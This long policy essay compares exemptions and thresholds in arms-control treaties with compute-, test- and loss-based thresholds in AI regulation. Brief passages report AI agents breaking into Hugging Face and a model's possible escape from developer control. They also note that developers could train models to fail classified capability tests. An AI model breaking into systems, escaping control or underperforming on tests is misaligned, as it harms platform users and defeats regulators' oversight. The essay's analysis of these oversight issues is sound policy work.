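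The two sides had the same argument in the START negotiations, where the United States wanted to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber and the Soviet Union wanted to exclude it entirely. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, they agreed to exclude it in return for another Soviet declaration, which was politically but not legally binding. The Soviet Union again promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental capability, and accepted separate limits of 300 Backfires in its air force and 200 in its navy. This improved on SALT II's limit on the production rate, which slowed the fleet's growth without capping its size. Even so, START left as many as 500 bombers outside its legal limits.

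### Exemptions for classes of ships, plants and missiles

Unlike a list of names, a class exemption can release items that do not exist yet. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited the total tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines, had a class exemption for small surface warships in its Article 8. Ships of 600 tons or less were exempt whatever their armament. Ships of more than 600 and up to 2,000 tons were exempt only if they had none of the following:

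- a gun with a calibre above 6.1 inches
- more than four guns with a calibre above 3 inches
- equipment for launching torpedoes
- a design speed above 20 knots

A 1,500-ton escort ship with four 4-inch guns and a speed of 16 knots would therefore have been exempt, but adding a single torpedo tube would have made it count toward the limits. The features kept the exemption close to its purpose, since a slow ship without torpedoes was of little use in a battle between fleets. They also let each navy work out in advance whether a planned ship would count. For ships of 600 tons or less, size was the only test, so even a fast torpedo boat could be exempt. Some navies later designed ships to fit this exemption.

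The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997, combines a class exemption with two thresholds. Many ordinary chemical plants could be adapted to make weapons, but a duty to declare all of them would produce an enormous list. The Convention has strict rules for chemicals that appear on its "schedules", which list chemical weapons, their ingredients and related substances. For most other organic chemicals, Part IX of its Verification Annex requires a state to declare a plant site if, in the previous year, either of these was true:

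- the site produced more than 200 tonnes of such chemicals in total
- a plant at the site produced more than 30 tonnes of one such chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine

The lower threshold exists because a plant that already handles phosphorus, fluorine or sulphur is a greater concern. Nerve agents contain phosphorus, many also contain fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. The lower threshold counts each chemical separately, so a site whose only plant makes 25 tonnes each of three different phosphorus compounds exceeds neither threshold, even though it produces 75 tonnes in total.

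The Convention exempts sites that made only hydrocarbons or explosives. Without this exemption, the 200-tonne threshold would cover oil refineries, which produce vast quantities of organic chemicals but usually lack the equipment for making chemical weapons. The exemption applies only to sites that make these products "exclusively", so a refinery that also makes 250 tonnes of an alcohol used as a solvent must be declared. This prevents a company from using the exemption to avoid declaring a second production line. A harmless change in a site's products can also create a new duty to declare it, but the burden is light because the duty is only to report.

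START's class exemptions relied on differences between weapons. According to a White House fact sheet, the treaty did not affect long-range air-launched cruise missiles with conventional warheads if the other side could distinguish them from nuclear ones.

Another START definition uses a date to exempt, in effect, a single weapon. The treaty defined an air-launched cruise missile as one of a type flight-tested from an aircraft, or deployed on a bomber, after 31 December 1986. The US government's commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, explains that American negotiators chose the date to leave out the Tomahawk, a sea-launched missile that the United States had tested from an aircraft before then. A reader without this history could not tell which missile the date was meant to exempt. The date would also have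 exempted any other missile with the same test history, which a clause naming the Tomahawk would have avoided.

### Exemptions for testing, training and space launch

A state needs launchers to test missiles and train crews, even under an agreement that limits its arsenal. SALT II therefore left test and training launchers out of its totals. START's definition of a deployed silo launcher excluded silos used for tests, training or space launches. Because these exemptions depend on what a launcher is for, the parties do not have to revise them whenever a state builds a new range or develops a new rocket.

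Exemptions by purpose are difficult because the owner can change the purpose without changing the equipment. A silo that launches satellites can also hold an intercontinental missile, and an observer may be unable to tell which use the owner intends. START therefore added limits that did not depend on intentions. It allowed each side no more than ten silo and mobile launchers at its space launch facilities, unless the parties agreed otherwise, and required at least 100 kilometres between these facilities and missile bases. It also required mobile training launchers to be full-scale models physically incapable of launching a missile.

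The rules were stricter for a state that wanted to turn part of a former missile base into a space launch facility. Under the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement, it first had to remove all strategic weapons and support equipment, eliminate the launchers on the rest of the base, and let the other side confirm this in a final inspection. It could never re-establish the missile base. The Soviet Union also had to destroy 154 silos for its heavy SS-18 missile and could not keep any of them for space launches. Otherwise it could have met part of this obligation by declaring a new purpose for the silos.

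SALT II took a similar approach to drones, exempting unarmed ones based on their purpose. An unarmed drone did not count as a cruise missile if its external design distinguished it from one, but neither side could convert such drones into cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres.

### Conditions that limit an exemption

Most exemptions in these treaties have at least one limiting condition. The table gives an example of each main condition. The example for visible difference comes from SALT II, and the others come from START's Agreed Statements.

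| Condition | What was exempt | How the condition worked |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Engineering models of missile silos at Hill Air Force Base, Utah | The United States could have four, enough to support each of its four types of intercontinental missile |
| Place | Old B-52 bombers in storage, which the United States did not have to exhibit | They had to stay at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base until the United States eliminated them |
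| Expiry | Six unused launchers at Cape Canaveral, in a location the treaty would have forbidden | The exemption ended once they contained or launched a long-range ballistic missile |
| Visible difference | 31 Soviet Bison tankers | The Soviet Union had six months to give them features showing that they could not serve as heavy bombers |
| Duty to consult | Silos built to replace heavy-missile silos after an accident or in other exceptional circumstances | The owner had to give the joint commission its reasons and plans before relocating a silo |

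A numerical limit prevents an owner from expanding an exempt stock, but the other side must be able to count the items, which is easier if they have to stay in one place. The expiry conditions in START depend on events rather than dates. This suits an exemption for something that is harmless because nobody uses it, since the exemption ends when use begins. Similarly, a ban on re-establishing a site ensures that the exemption written for it ends once the site is gone.

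Visible differences matter most when an exempt item closely resembles a covered one. SALT II required "functionally related observable differences", meaning features visible to satellites and other national means of observation that showed whether an aircraft could perform a bomber's mission. A tanker painted a different colour would not have qualified, because its owner could repaint it and the colour did not affect whether it could drop bombs. START let each side choose the distinguishing features of its own bombers, and the other side could object in the joint commission to features it found inadequate. Inspectors then had to check for those features.

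Drafters can also relax a rule instead of lifting it completely. START required missile storage facilities to be at least 100 kilometres from areas where mobile missiles were deployed. Two existing Soviet facilities, at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, could be as close as 20 kilometres, but had to be at least 60 kilometres from certain parts of the missile bases.

The most elaborate conditions applied to American submarines. The United States wanted to modify up to two Poseidon missile submarines to carry combat swimmers without the expense of destroying their launch tubes. The Thirty-third Agreed Statement allowed this and exempted the submarines and their home ports from inspection. In return, the submarines could not be based at the ports used by missile submarines. Twice a year, the Soviet Union could ask to see inside each modified submarine while it was in its home port. The United States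 then had to open all the tubes within 24 hours and leave them open for at least 12 hours.

The 16 tubes on each submarine still counted as 16 launchers towards the United States' limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles, and as 160 warheads towards its limit of 6,000, until it eliminated them. The exemption therefore gave the United States no additional nuclear forces. It replaced ordinary inspections and elimination with a simpler check suited to the submarines' new use.

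### Do named exemptions only reward bargaining power?

One objection to naming exempt items is that the exemptions reflect who had the strongest bargaining position, not a principled difference between the items. START offers some support for this. The United States refused to accept any limits on its existing cooperation with the United Kingdom, which included the sale of Trident submarine missiles, and the First Agreed Statement exempted that cooperation. The Backfire stayed out of two treaties because the Soviet Union would not agree to count it.

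But most of the named exemptions in START covered items of little military value, such as cargo aircraft and unused launchers. At least five of the treaty's agreed statements relaxed a rule for particular Soviet aircraft, missiles or sites, and at least six did so for American ones. The two countries had roughly equal bargaining power, which weakens this balance as evidence against the objection. A small state negotiating with a large one might have obtained fewer exemptions, even for equally harmless equipment.

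A better test is whether an exemption fits the purpose of the rule and whether its conditions limit the risk. The three cargo Bisons clearly pass. The Tu-142 is less clear, because its design was essentially the same as a bomber's, and the Backfire fails if the higher estimates of its range were right. Politics also affected the form of some exemptions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, the conditions on the Tu-95RTs were put in separate letters to accommodate Soviet domestic politics. The letters were legally binding, so this did not weaken the conditions.

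Without named exemptions, a powerful state could still press for a general definition that suited it, as the Tomahawk's cut-off date shows. Such a definition may also exempt other items, and outsiders may not realise whom it benefits. A named exemption makes the concession public and limits it to the listed items. So although bargaining power explains much about which items get exemptions, naming them can reduce how much a powerful state gains.

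### Bringing new kinds of weapon up for discussion

Unlike an exemption, which removes weapons from a treaty's coverage, START's Second Agreed Statement deals with new weapons that the treaty might need to cover. If one party thought a new weapon could be a new kind of strategic offensive arm, it could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's forum for resolving such questions. It did not first have to prove that the weapon met one of the treaty's definitions. According to the US commentary, the statement changed neither side's rights or duties, because another article already allowed a party to raise such questions. The negotiators included it only for emphasis.

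Boost-glide vehicles, which a rocket accelerates before they glide towards a target, show why this could be useful. START banned air-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres, but under the Fourth Agreed Statement the ban did not apply to missiles that use aerodynamic lift to sustain their flight, so it did not cover air-launched boost-glide weapons. According to the commentary, such vehicles might still count as a new kind of strategic offensive arm, depending on their characteristics, so either side could have raised them in the commission.

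SALT II had gone further for bombers by including future types that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a way "similar or superior" to the listed types. The parties still had to agree on criteria for applying this open standard. START's Second Agreed Statement did not include new weapons in the treaty even in principle. It gave a concerned party the right to discuss a new weapon, but did not require the other side to stop building it during the discussion.

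## Training compute as the threshold for AI

Legislators who want a numerical threshold for AI have mostly chosen training compute. A system's owner can calculate it from the design, but outsiders can usually only estimate it, as with the range of a cruise missile. The main laws and bills that use training compute set the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of its recent models fell below 10²⁶ FLOP.

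### How to estimate training compute

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters every time) performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. If *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, the total is therefore:

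*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP and exceed the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the model's parameters, so *N* has to be the number active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone who used the full parameter count by mistake would get 6 × 10²⁵ and conclude that the model was far above the European threshold.

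The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's theoretical speed and the share of that speed achieved in practice. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of initial training, on chips with a theoretical speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed the chips would have performed 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but they apparently performed about a third of that number. An outsider who knew the chip-hours and guessed a share between 20 and 50 per cent would have estimated the total at between 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

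The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method if the developer believes its estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin rarely matters when models differ by factors of ten, but in the example above it gives a range of 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which includes the threshold.

### The argument for compute and its premises

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the standard defence of this proxy in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous, that developers can estimate the amount of compute before training, and that outsiders can verify it. They conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter for models that need closer scrutiny, but should not rely on it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs.

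Research on scaling links training compute to capability. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that a language model's prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew. In their data, ten times as much compute reduced the error by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. But this pattern describes the effect of more compute with a given training method, so two models trained with the same compute in different years, or by different companies, are not necessarily equally capable.

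Sara Hooker made this point in her July 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the formula above, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so the better model used less than a fifth of the compute. Hooker also objected that the thresholds ignored techniques that improve a model's answers after training. She considered the relationship between compute and risk too uncertain for a fixed number, and proposed combining thresholds that change over time with other measures of risk.

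Other researchers have estimated how fast training methods improve. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that rate continued, the compute needed to match a model that took *C*₀ would fall after *t* months to:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8)

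After three years, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This estimate is uncertain, and with a halving time of 14 months, the slow end of the researchers' range, the figure would be 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In either case, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP set in late 2023 would by now miss models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

A legislature therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. If the rule is meant to cover systems that reach a fixed level of danger, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as methods improve, but if it is meant to cover only the most advanced developers, the threshold should rise as they buy more chips. The American supercomputer threshold was only ever raised. For AI there are reasons to move the threshold in either direction, and much of the recent dispute is about which reasons should prevail.

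Training compute is also a poor indicator of what kind of ability a model has, as the earlier example of harmless weather models showed. President Biden's executive order on AI (2023) partly addressed this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold.

The claim that developers can estimate compute in advance is stronger. They have to reserve chips and plan the run, and the formula needs only two numbers, whereas no test can measure a model's abilities before the model exists. Training after the main run is harder to estimate, because a developer may continue it for as long as the model improves and may not know at the start how long that will be.

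Outside verification is possible in principle, since large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't tell from a data centre's size how much of its capacity went into one model, and developers keep their totals secret for competitive reasons. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had to work from Anthropic's overall supply of computing power when he speculated that Mythos, one of its strongest models, took around 10²⁷ FLOP. Such estimates can easily be off by a factor of several, because the same chips also run experiments and serve customers. A regulator with access to a company's records could make a much more accurate estimate.

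Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's doubts about the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, two months after her paper appeared, and it improved its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations cannot reliably identify the most dangerous large models, but it is still useful for separating large general models from the great majority of AI systems, such as spam filters and speech recognisers, which is the role Heim and Koessler had in mind.

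### The thresholds in law and in bills

| Rule | Training compute | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | In force; duties for these models began in August 2025 | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | The Secretary of Commerce could have changed it |
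| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect in January 2027 | The legislature |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (US Senate) | More than 10²⁶ | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted | Congress |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | More than 10²⁵ | Private draft circulating in Congress | Still open to revision |

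The EU's threshold is the easiest to change of those in force. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

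The Act also makes the exact threshold less important. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it knows that the model will. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Designation works much like the INF Treaty's list of named missiles, except that the Commission can add a model after the law has taken effect.

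California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grants no such power of designation. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can make the change. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

The two American bills impose heavier duties above their thresholds than California does. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would forbid developers to release a covered model unless they joined an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least a million dollars a day. Anthropic's draft would require risk testing, published safety plans and regular review by outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Under this draft, the Department of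 Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than a billion dollars in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so its threshold could replace California's and New York's for those duties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that a federal bill should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. The blogger Zvi agreed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and would let federal law displace state rules only on the specific matters it covers.

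### What the total includes

These thresholds mean little without a rule for which compute to count. The recitals of the EU's AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, include all activities meant to improve a model before release, including initial training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. For a model from 2020, both rules would usually have given almost the same total as the formula, but developers now do much more after the initial run.

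In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from one takes about six. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best trillion. Generating the attempts takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP and learning from them takes 6 × 10²³. If only the learning counts, the model's total rises from 9 × 10²⁴ to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and stays below the EU's threshold. If the attempts also count, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

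The more natural reading of both laws includes the attempts, since the model cannot learn without them. Much of the other work in this stage is running the programs the model writes and checking the results. Those programs may use few floating-point operations even when they take many machines, so counting those operations understates the computing resources the stage uses.

Synthetic data, text that a model writes for another model to learn from, can make it unclear whose computation counts. If the same developer used a model with 400 billion active parameters to write 3 trillion of its training tokens, that alone would add 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and bring the total to 1.14 × 10²⁵. A developer that obtained the same text from someone else might not know how much computation was used to produce it. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so it is less clear whether California would count any of this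 computation.

Distillation is a related technique in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Training a student with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the student may acquire much of the ability of a teacher trained with fifty times as much. A threshold that counts only the student's own compute would therefore miss capable models, while one that adds the teacher's compute would cover every student of a large model, however limited. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 avoided this choice by covering a distilled model if its teacher was a frontier model and the computation for the student cost more than five million dollars.

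When one company modifies a model that another company trained, the Commission's guidelines give the modifier a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original training used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out how much compute its training used, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule exempts thousands of businesses that make small adjustments to published models.

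The one-third limit can also miss large gains in ability. DeepSeek turned the base version of V3 into a reasoning model, R1, with about 5 per cent of the chip-hours used to train V3. On problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, V3 scored 39 per cent and R1 scored 80 per cent. A different company doing the same work would have been far below the limit. The share of extra compute is only loosely related to the gain in ability, whereas START's test for a new type of missile could rely on measurements closely related to performance, such as length and launch weight.

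SB 53 seems to go to the opposite extreme. It adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run, so any modified version of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP is also above 10²⁶, however small the modification. This has limited effect because the law's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

Finally, training compute leaves out the computation done when people use a model. A reasoning model may write a million tokens before it answers a hard question, and a company can run thousands of copies on one project. Both can increase what the model achieves without adding to its training total. But a rule that added up all use would measure how popular a model is. At 2 × 10¹⁴ operations for an answer of a thousand tokens, the example model would reach 10²⁵ on use alone after 50 billion answers, even if every answer were as routine as a recipe. A regulator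 could instead ask how much computation a model is allowed to use on each task, but that figure depends on the customer's budget and can change daily.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, and its draft bill uses that figure. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft in a post on 17 October, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes in part. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but expected the bill as written to "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

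Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he objected that the proposed threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP used to train leading models. He argued that smaller firms would then have to pay for safeguards meant for more advanced systems, an expense that rich companies could bear more easily.

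Four days later Anthropic released information relevant to his figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The same day, Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many of them considerably less. These included some that had advanced the frontier.

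The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the fullest account of McCandlish's reasons. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems take over more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much. He concluded that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. He added that reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the July 2026 Hugging Face incident outside the rules. In that incident, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into a platform where developers share AI models. This last claim about the threshold is hard to assess because he acknowledged that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use.

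Anthropic gave no total for any individual model, and nobody outside the company has confirmed its claim, which allows for exceptions because it covers only "most" models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported McCandlish's clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement was compatible with higher totals for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If so, Sacks could be right that some leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOP, and McCandlish could still be right about most of Anthropic's. Anthropic also may not have counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts, so some totals might be higher under European rules.

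Even with these reservations, the statement is informative, partly because Anthropic had expected its models to grow. In March 2025, according to a note that Willison (2025) reposted, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The new claim also weakens Sacks's comparison. If some frontier models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and the existing American threshold does not cover them.

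Whether a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small firms depends on the rule's other criteria. On chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for two dollars an hour, a training run of that size costs about 14 million dollars. A well-funded start-up can afford that now, and the price will fall as chips improve. A rule based on compute alone would therefore cover more and more companies, as Sacks predicted. But according to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft also has a size test, which covers only developers that earn more than 500 million dollars a year from AI or spend more than a billion on AI research. With that test, the threshold would cover few start-ups today, although it could cover them as they grow.

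Some also suspect that Anthropic wants rules its smaller competitors cannot afford. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* concedes that regulation often helps established companies, but finds Anthropic's long record of concern about safety convincing. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so a lower threshold may bring in more of its models than of theirs. That counts against the idea that the threshold was chosen to spare Anthropic, but it does not answer the complaint about costs, which a large company can still bear more easily than a small one.

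A lower threshold might not solve Anthropic's own problem for long. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both statements, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it. On this view, the mistake is to measure compute per training run. A company might use 10²⁷ FLOP on thousands of experiments to find a method that then trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the laws would count only the final training run.

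Regulators could instead look at the total computation a developer uses for research in a year. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, though to inform the public and not as a threshold. Developers would find it harder to stay under a yearly threshold by splitting work into small runs, and outsiders could compare the total with the number of chips a company owns. But because the total would cover the whole company, it could not show which of the company's models needs testing.

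OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing shared limits on pretraining loss, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes an employee of the evaluation organisation METR, speaking in a personal capacity, who thought this a step in the right direction from compute because so much of the acceleration comes from efficiency. Kaplan objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, which a count of training compute can at least include.

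## Tested capability as the threshold for AI

Testing a finished model measures its danger more directly than counting its training compute does. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in their ability to break into a computer network, and a test can show the difference. But the result also depends on how the test works, so drafters have to specify the test in the rule as well as the threshold score.

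### What a rule based on tests has to specify

Suppose a law covers any AI model that can break into well-defended computer networks. Its drafters need to choose a set of tasks, such as 100 simulated networks, and a pass mark, such as 50 successful break-ins. They need to specify the tools, time and number of attempts the model gets. They also have to decide who runs the test and when, since a developer's staff may use a model for months before the public can.

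The test procedure can affect the result as much as the model does. If a model breaks into a certain network in 5 per cent of its attempts, it will probably fail a test that allows only one attempt. With 50 independent attempts, it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who can easily retry.

Luck also affects the result. A model that would succeed on 55 per cent of such networks in the long run has about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below the pass mark of 50 on a test of 100. If the developer could run three such tests and report only the lowest score, the chance of staying below the pass mark would rise to about 35 per cent. With 400 networks and a pass mark of 200, the chance in a single test is only about 2 per cent, but building realistic tasks is expensive.

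Testers can often improve a model's score with better tools, clearer instructions or some extra training. If *H* is the set of methods they try and *s*(*x*, *h*) is the score of model *x* with method *h*, the measured value is the best score they find:

*m*(*x*) = max *s*(*x*, *h*), for *h* in *H*

Trying another method can raise this value but never lower it, so, barring luck, the result is a lower limit on what the model can do. The INF Treaty's rule for ballistic missiles had the same weakness, because it defined a missile's range as the longest distance over which its owner had tested it.

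### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the Departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to determine the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order itself contains no compute figure or pass mark.

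The order assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and other defence officials. It is unclear whether the determination means choosing the threshold, classifying a particular model or both, but the order names nobody else for either task.

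The order provides no appeal, and its final section rules out any right enforceable in court against the government, so an American developer that disagrees with the NSA can only try to persuade it. By contrast, START I let the owner of a large aircraft argue its case in the joint commission, and the EU's AI Act lets a developer contest the presumption of systemic risk.

This matters less than it would under a licensing law, because a designation has few formal consequences. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. The order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. It also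 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, so the government may want to distribute some of the models it has designated as a possible danger.

It is less clear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the administration asked OpenAI in June to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organisations first. That month the government also used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models. A developer that has seen these actions may not feel free to decline a review.

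An official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework by 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At a White House meeting the next day, officials told companies that open-weight models would not be subject to the tests, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the threshold covered too many models or too few.

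The government has good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train a model to fail them, and the tasks might reveal which weaknesses American agencies know how to exploit. These reasons apply less to keeping secret the type of ability tested or the consequences of a given score. Kaplow's argument for rules was that people can apply them to their own plans, but a developer cannot do that with a classified threshold. It has to bring its model to the government and ask. The order allows this, and agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

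Secrecy does make the threshold easy to change, since an agency can revise a classified benchmark much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued for a flexible framework, saying a formal regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. But developers then face the risk that the threshold will change without warning. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, complained that the United States had no "statutory, predictable process" for these evaluations, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. He added that a voluntary framework covering only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

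The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers. Even a perfect benchmark would not stop developers from declining, because participation is voluntary.

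### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measurement, which needs no set of tasks. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a text it has not trained on is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that came next. If a model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their losses would be 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the average would be 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.15, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

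Pachocki's OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of several models on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results. He expects further major abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

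That uncertainty is Pachocki's main argument for the metric. Testers can only write tests for abilities they have thought of, while loss has kept falling as models gained abilities that nobody had predicted. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. One possible milestone is a successor to reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. A limit on loss would apply to models at or below the threshold, since better models have lower loss. PYMNTS noted in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that Pachocki set no first limit or date.

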